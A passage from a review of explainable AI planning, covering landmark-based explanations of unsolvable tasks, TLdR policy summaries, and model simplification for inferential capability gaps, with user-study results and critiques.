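The first five domains were solvable until the researchers forbade plans from achieving a chosen landmark. The method did much better on these than on the competition problems, which took at least eight minutes on average. An operator would have to wait 34 minutes for an answer in Over-Rover. The explanation needed about 14 percent of the full model in Satellite but 96 percent in Over-tpp.

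In one Over-Rover problem, the rover had eight goals and not enough energy for all of them. The method found that the user needed to know how much energy the rover had and how much its actions used, and it named two goals that the rover could not achieve. This helps someone who did not know about the shortage. An operator deciding which goals to drop would also need to know the other combinations of goals that fail, which Fouilhé and colleagues' system provides.

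### More than one reason, and reasons without landmarks

A task can be impossible for several reasons, but the 2019 method reports only the least demanding explanation. *Computing Minimal Unsolvable and Maximal Solvable Abstractions of Planning Problems* (Welt, Santos Teixeira and Glimm, 2023) gives algorithms that list every minimal unsolvable abstraction, meaning one that becomes solvable if any further fact is deleted. They also find the smallest sets of facts whose deletion makes the original task solvable, called repairs.

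To make the task solvable, a repair must delete at least one fact from every minimal unsolvable abstraction. If it missed one, that abstraction would remain and the task would still be unsolvable. In the paper's small example, an action needs a fact that is false at the start and that no action can make true. This fact appears in both minimal unsolvable abstractions, and deleting it alone makes the task solvable. An engineer can then decide whether the starting state or the action's precondition is wrong. The paper is purely theoretical, and the number of combinations to check can grow very quickly.

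Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, extend landmarks to tasks with continuous quantities, such as a battery that drains as a rover drives. Their method first ignores the battery and lists every route up to a chosen length. It then finds the longest sequence of places that all the routes visit in the same order, and checks which of these the rover can reach when the battery is taken into account. In their example, a rover on a grid must collect two samples and reach its base. Two steep cells drain its battery, and cell 13 is the first waypoint it cannot reach.

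The method reports cell 13 but, unlike the 2019 method, does not supply the missing fact, so the engineer has to work out that the battery is to blame. It is also uninformative when the routes share only the start and the goal, as happened in two of Sarwar and Ray's six types of test problem. Simple landmarks have the same weakness, since a taxi with many possible routes need not pass any particular street. When a landmark is a long list of alternatives, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest also showing the user an example of a failed plan.

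Krarup and colleagues, including David Smith, a co-author of the 2019 paper, compare the original plan with the best plan that satisfies the user's request, without using landmarks. They treat an impossible request as having an extremely bad plan. Their program deletes constraints from both planning tasks until the two plans are equally good, and treats the deleted constraints as the cause of the difference, as in their study of how people explain plans. It prefers deletions that leave the original plan's quality unchanged. For example, deleting the need to drive would make two trucks equally good, but would do little to explain to the user why one was worse.

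This approach could also help an expert who knows every rule but has not seen which one matters, because it does not assume that the user is missing a fact. With the fastest search strategy the researchers tested, the program took 218 seconds on average to find a first suitable explanation, compared with 323 seconds for an unguided search. However, they had added the constraints at random, and a person would be unlikely to request some of them, such as using a hoist from the wrong location.

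## What can an agent do when its plan or its reasoning is too complicated to follow?

The explanations so far assume that the user can take in the agent's plan and, given the missing facts, can see what follows from them. But when actions have uncertain outcomes, a plan has to cover everything that might happen, which can mean thousands of cases. Even someone who knows every rule of a task may be unable to work out why no better plan exists. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati address the first problem in *TLdR* (2020) by summarising the plan. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), they address the second by simplifying the task the user has to think about.

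### Waypoints that every run shares

The example in *TLdR* is a digital assistant that plans a trip from home to a flight. Trains may be late and traffic heavy, so a fixed list of steps isn't enough. The assistant needs a policy, which specifies an action for each state the traveller might reach. Even the small version on Sreedharan and colleagues' conference poster has 30 fluents and 27 actions, and its policy covers 100 states.

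Few travellers would want to read all of that. The assistant could give one instruction at a time, but then travellers could not judge whether the whole trip suited them. TLdR lists the main waypoints in order: the station, the shuttle stop, the airport, gate 10 and the plane. The traveller can then ask about one of them, for instance whether they can avoid the shuttle.

The method needs a model of the task that gives a single starting state, a goal and the possible outcomes of each action. Researchers call such a task a stochastic shortest path problem. The policy does not have to be optimal.

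The waypoints are policy landmarks, meaning facts that hold at some point in every run of the policy that reaches the goal. The work on impossible tasks used landmarks of the task, which must hold at some point however the agent reaches the goal. If the traveller could reach the airport by taxi or train but the policy always uses a taxi, "in a taxi" is a landmark of the policy but not of the task. Being at the gate is a landmark of both, because nobody can board without going there. Every landmark of the task is also a landmark of the policy, so using policy landmarks loses no waypoints and may add some that show what this particular policy does.

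### Extracting the waypoints

Standard software extracts landmarks from tasks in which every action has only one possible outcome. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore turn the policy into such a task. They create one action for each state the policy can reach. This action requires all the facts that are true in that state and adds every new fact that the policy's chosen action could produce there. It never makes a fact false.

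For example, a policy might be to take a taxi to the airport, walk to the gate and board. The taxi stops at the north or south entrance, depending on traffic. The conversion produces five actions.

| Action | Requires | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Call a taxi | at home | in a taxi |
| Ride to the airport | in a taxi | at the north entrance; at the south entrance |
| Walk from the north entrance | at the north entrance | at the gate |
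| Walk from the south entrance | at the south entrance | at the gate |
| Board | at the gate | on the plane |

To get on the plane, the traveller has to call the taxi, ride in it, walk from one of the entrances and board. Every plan that achieves this requires "in a taxi" and "at the gate", so the software reports those two facts, in that order. It doesn't report either entrance, because a plan can use the other one.

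Anything the software finds this way is a policy landmark. The converted task can reproduce every real run, because facts never disappear from it and each action's requirements still hold when the action is taken. A fact that every plan in the converted task requires must therefore be true at some point during every successful run.

However, the software can miss landmarks, because the converted task also allows plans that could never happen. Suppose a faulty check-in machine prints either a boarding pass or a bag tag, but never both. The traveller has to fetch the other from a help desk and then return to the departure hall, so every run includes the help desk. But in the converted task, the machine's action produces both the pass and the tag, so a plan can skip the help desk, and the summary leaves it out.

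Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a larger conversion, with a separate action for each possible outcome, misses no landmarks. They used the smaller conversion in their tests because finding every landmark was not their priority. A program could also test a fact exactly in a simpler way. Since the policy lists every state it can reach, the program could remove the states in which the fact is true and check whether any path to the goal remains. If none does, the fact is a landmark.

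The landmarks also fit MaxQ, an earlier framework for dividing uncertain tasks into subtasks. Each landmark becomes a subtask, and the agent still takes the same basic actions at the same expected cost. A user who wants more detail can pick two neighbouring landmarks, and the agent repeats the method between them.

Landmarks can help find a policy as well as describe one. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) uses the task's landmarks as intermediate goals during planning. Its planner did significantly better than a standard one on five of six benchmarks.

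### Would people choose the same waypoints?

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 60 workers on Mechanical Turk. Half saw a policy for a trip and half saw one for delivering a package, both without probabilities or costs. Each person was given a list of 13 facts and chose the four they would use as subgoals in a summary. Six of the 13 facts were landmarks in the travel task, and five were landmarks in the delivery task.

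The researchers kept the 41 people who correctly answered factual questions about the policy. Of their 164 choices, 125 (76.2 percent) were landmarks. Random choices would have been landmarks about 42 percent of the time. The preference for landmarks was statistically significant for both travel (p = 0.0000093) and delivery (p = 0.000533).

So people who have studied a whole policy mostly think landmarks belong in a summary of it. The study did not examine what someone learns from reading only the summary, as a real user would.

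The researchers also counted landmarks in problems from planning competitions. The table gives the average counts, which exclude facts that are true at the start or are part of the goal.

| Domain | Task landmarks | Policy landmarks | States the policy can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
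| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |

The summary is most useful in Triangle Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tyre on the way to its destination. The task itself has no landmarks between start and goal, but the policy has about six, which summarize almost 4,000 states. In Exploding Blocksworld, putting a block down can make it explode. For one such problem with 362 reachable states, the landmarks showed the order in which the policy would achieve its five goals.

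In Elevator, using seven landmarks to summarize 13 states doesn't shorten the explanation much. The more predictable a task is, the more of the policy turns into landmarks. For nearly predictable tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the task's landmarks and adding the policy's only if the user wants more.

### What the summary leaves out

A summary of this kind omits everything that happens in only some runs. This keeps it short but removes the contingencies that made the policy complicated. The traveller cannot tell from the list of waypoints what the assistant will do if a train is cancelled.

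The summary also omits probabilities and costs. Policy landmarks depend only on the runs that reach the goal, and the method works even if most runs fail. A policy that nearly always gets the traveller onto the plane could have the same summary as one that rarely does.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, which uses the agent's own estimates of how good each action would be to identify important states, then shows short sequences around them. It could therefore include a critical decision that TLdR would skip because only some runs reach it.

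TLdR gives every user the same summary. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an engineer looking at a rover's policy may want to know about fuel and engines, while a geologist may care only about the samples. They suggest combining landmarks with abstraction to serve both, but they did not build this.

Pandya, Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon later tested whether landmarks help people act, in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023). They asked people to work with a simulated robot in a maze where one partner has to stand on a button to open a door for the other. The researchers grouped recorded games by strategy and looked for states that all the games in a group shared. They showed participants these states as pictures with captions from a language model.

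They recruited 49 people and kept the data of 43. In the maze, people who saw landmarks finished their first game significantly faster than people who got no explanation, but people who saw a plain video of a game did not. Landmarks gave no advantage later, when participants worked with a new partner that followed a random strategy. In a second task, which only required avoiding collisions, plain videos also made people significantly faster than no explanation. The groups were small, with only eight people playing the maze without an explanation.

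*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a more direct test of understanding. Twenty people read summaries of how teams of agents behave and then answered questions about them. They got 4.25 out of 6 right with a new type of summary and 3.1 with an older one, a significant difference. The study did not test TLdR's summaries, but the same kind of quiz would show what people learn from a list of landmarks.

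### Having the facts but missing the conclusion

A user may also struggle to follow the reasoning behind a plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that people who have the agent's exact model may still misjudge its plan, and that a systematic remedy would have to account for how people reason. The 2025 article attempts such a remedy.

In the paper's main example, a user asks a household robot to bake a cake, and the robot replies that it can't. Its planner accounted for arm movements, slips and every step of the recipe, and found no policy that works. The reason is that the robot has no whisk, but the user could study the planner's model for a long time without finding this out.

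Sreedharan and colleagues call this problem an inferential capability gap. They define it by how long someone takes to check whether a claim holds in a model, and count the time as infinite if the person can never do it. A gap exists when the user's time differs from the system's, but in practice they are interested in cases where the user is slower.

The claims are limits that rule out the user's alternatives. A claim can be that no policy costs less than a certain amount, that no policy has any chance of reaching the goal, or that no policy reaches it with more than a certain probability. The robot claims that it has no chance of baking a cake.

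The agent looks for a simpler model in which the user can check the claim more quickly. The simplification must be sound, meaning that if the claim holds in the simpler model, it also holds in the full one. Sreedharan and colleagues require this for all claims of these types, so that the agent never tells the user about a limit that does not exist.

They use four simplifications. In the full model, mixing produces plain batter with probability 0.5, batter with bubbles with probability 0.25, and otherwise no batter.

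| Simplification | What it does | Effect in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | deletes fluents and merges outcomes that become identical | without the fluent for bubbles, mixing produces batter with probability 0.75 |
| Determinization | lets the agent choose the outcome of each action | mixing can always produce batter |
| Decomposition | replaces the goal with one of its landmarks | the robot only has to make batter |
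| Local approximation | removes actions and fluents that the agent can never reach | the industrial mixer disappears, because the robot is not in a cake factory |

None of the four makes the task harder, because none raises the cost of the best policy or lowers its chance of success. So if the robot cannot make batter in the simplified kitchen, it cannot bake a cake in the real one. Mixing still requires a whisk in the simplified kitchen, so the claim holds.

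The robot then presents the claim, the simplified model and an example attempt that fails at the mixing step. Sreedharan and colleagues call this example an explanatory witness. It helps the user see the problem, though one failed attempt does not prove that all others would fail.

Not every simplification suits every question. Determinization, for example, makes the goal either certain or impossible to reach. The agent cannot use it to explain why a policy succeeds at most 60 percent of the time, because the policy would always succeed in the simplified model.

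Sreedharan and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that soundness keeps the explanation from creating unwarranted trust. Their simplified models are optimistic, so a user who took one literally would expect the robot to make perfect batter every time if it had a whisk. The authors require the agent to say that the model is a simplification, but their study did not test whether this is enough.

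*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) describes a method that also transforms models, but it looks for changes that would make the agent behave as the observer expected. In the kitchen, such a change might let the robot mix without a whisk. Sreedharan and colleagues instead keep the robot's answer the same and remove whatever the user doesn't need in order to check it.

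### How the earlier methods fit in

HELM uses only abstraction. The method for impossible tasks combines abstraction with decomposition, since it names a landmark that the agent cannot reach. The failed plans in its user studies are explanatory witnesses. TLdR supplies the landmarks that the new framework uses as subgoals in uncertain tasks. The framework also extends HELM's approach, which covered plans with certain outcomes, to policies and to questions about cost and probability.

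However, it is less personalised than HELM. Sreedharan and colleagues assume the user knows nothing about the model beforehand, and they leave for future work how to minimise what the agent has to tell the user.

### Searching for the simplest model

The agent could try every combination of simplifications and keep the one that makes the claim easiest to check. The number of combinations grows exponentially, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore propose a faster method, stratified search.

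1. The agent starts with a model that contains only the goal's fluents, and restores others until the claim holds.
2. Among the models that need the fewest fluents, it picks the one in which the claim is easiest to check.
3. It tries determinization, decomposition and local approximation in turn, keeping each one only if the claim still holds.

Local approximation comes last because an easier goal often leaves more actions that the agent can remove.

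Nobody has a formula for how hard a person will find a model, so the agent uses as a stand-in the time that planning software takes. The table shows average results on benchmark problems, with times in seconds.

| Domain | Type of claim | Model size, before and after | Solving time, before and after | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | cost | 67.4; 25.4 | 1.65; 1.22 | 96.8 |
| Elevators | cost | 75.4; 7.9 | 58.0; 1.09 | 9.7 |
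| Zenotravel | cost | 81; 26.2 | 534.1; 1.26 | 11,357 |
| Bottleneck | impossible | 145; 116.3 | 60.4; 1.62 | 56.1 |
| Constrained Blocksworld | probability | 115; 63.2 | 1.03; 0.88 | 6,477 |
| Drive | probability | 421.5; 51 | 0.06; 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | probability | 77.4; 19.1 | 53.6; 0.17 | 11.6 |

The simplified models were smaller in every domain and quicker to solve in all but Drive. But a user with a question about Zenotravel would have waited more than three hours for the explanation. The results also give little evidence of how well people would understand the simplified models, since a person may struggle with a model that a computer solves in a second.

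### Do simpler models help people?

To find out, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. The participants read a dialogue in which a system estimates how long it will take to reach a flight and a user asks why the trip can't take less than an hour. The answer contained a model of the trip and one example journey. Participants then chose from five options for how the traveller could save time, two of which were right.

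The six groups had 30 people each. One group saw a model with all four simplifications, four each saw a model with one simplification missing, and one saw the full model. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a question that checked whether they had read the instructions. The times below are averages for those who chose at least one right answer, and the p-values come from comparisons with the group that had all four simplifications.

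| Model | Length (characters) | Right answers | Time (seconds) | p-value | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 238 | – | 85% |
| No determinization | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 281 | 0.096 | 81% |
| No local approximation | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 370 | 0.002 | 81% |
| No decomposition | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 249 | 0.343 | 67% |
| No abstraction | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 300 | 0.029 | 67% |
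| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 394 | 0.0004 | 90% |

People with the simplest model needed 40 percent less time than people with the full one. This is firmer evidence than the Sokoban experiment provided, because the groups were larger and the researchers reported statistical tests. But some of the difference is just reading time. The groups differed by about two and a half minutes, and the full explanation is about 3,100 characters longer, which takes roughly two minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

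Sreedharan and colleagues reply that text length cannot fully explain how long people took, because people without local approximation took longer than people without abstraction despite having shorter text. That is a reasonable point, but the two groups' confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference.

Simplification did not clearly make people more accurate. The article describes a drastic fall in right answers, from 22 with the simplest model to 18 with the full one, but the researchers had excluded nine people from the full-model group and only three from the other. Among those who remained, 86 percent were right with the full model and 81 percent with the simplest. If the long text made some people run out of time, the exclusions hide part of the full model's difficulty. But even if everyone excluded is counted as wrong, the difference between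 18 of 30 and 22 of 30 could easily be chance.

The evidence for the individual simplifications is uneven. Removing unreachable actions and fluents saved a lot of time. The result for abstraction would not remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons, and leaving out determinization or decomposition made no significant difference to speed. The group without decomposition gave the fewest right answers, perhaps because they had to think through the whole trip to the plane, not just the part up to the terminal.

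The full model, which took people longest, also had the highest satisfaction rating. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that its length impressed readers, and they warn against judging explanations by satisfaction alone. The warning is sensible, but 19 of 21 people were satisfied with the full model and 23 of 27 with the simplest one, a difference too small to need explaining.
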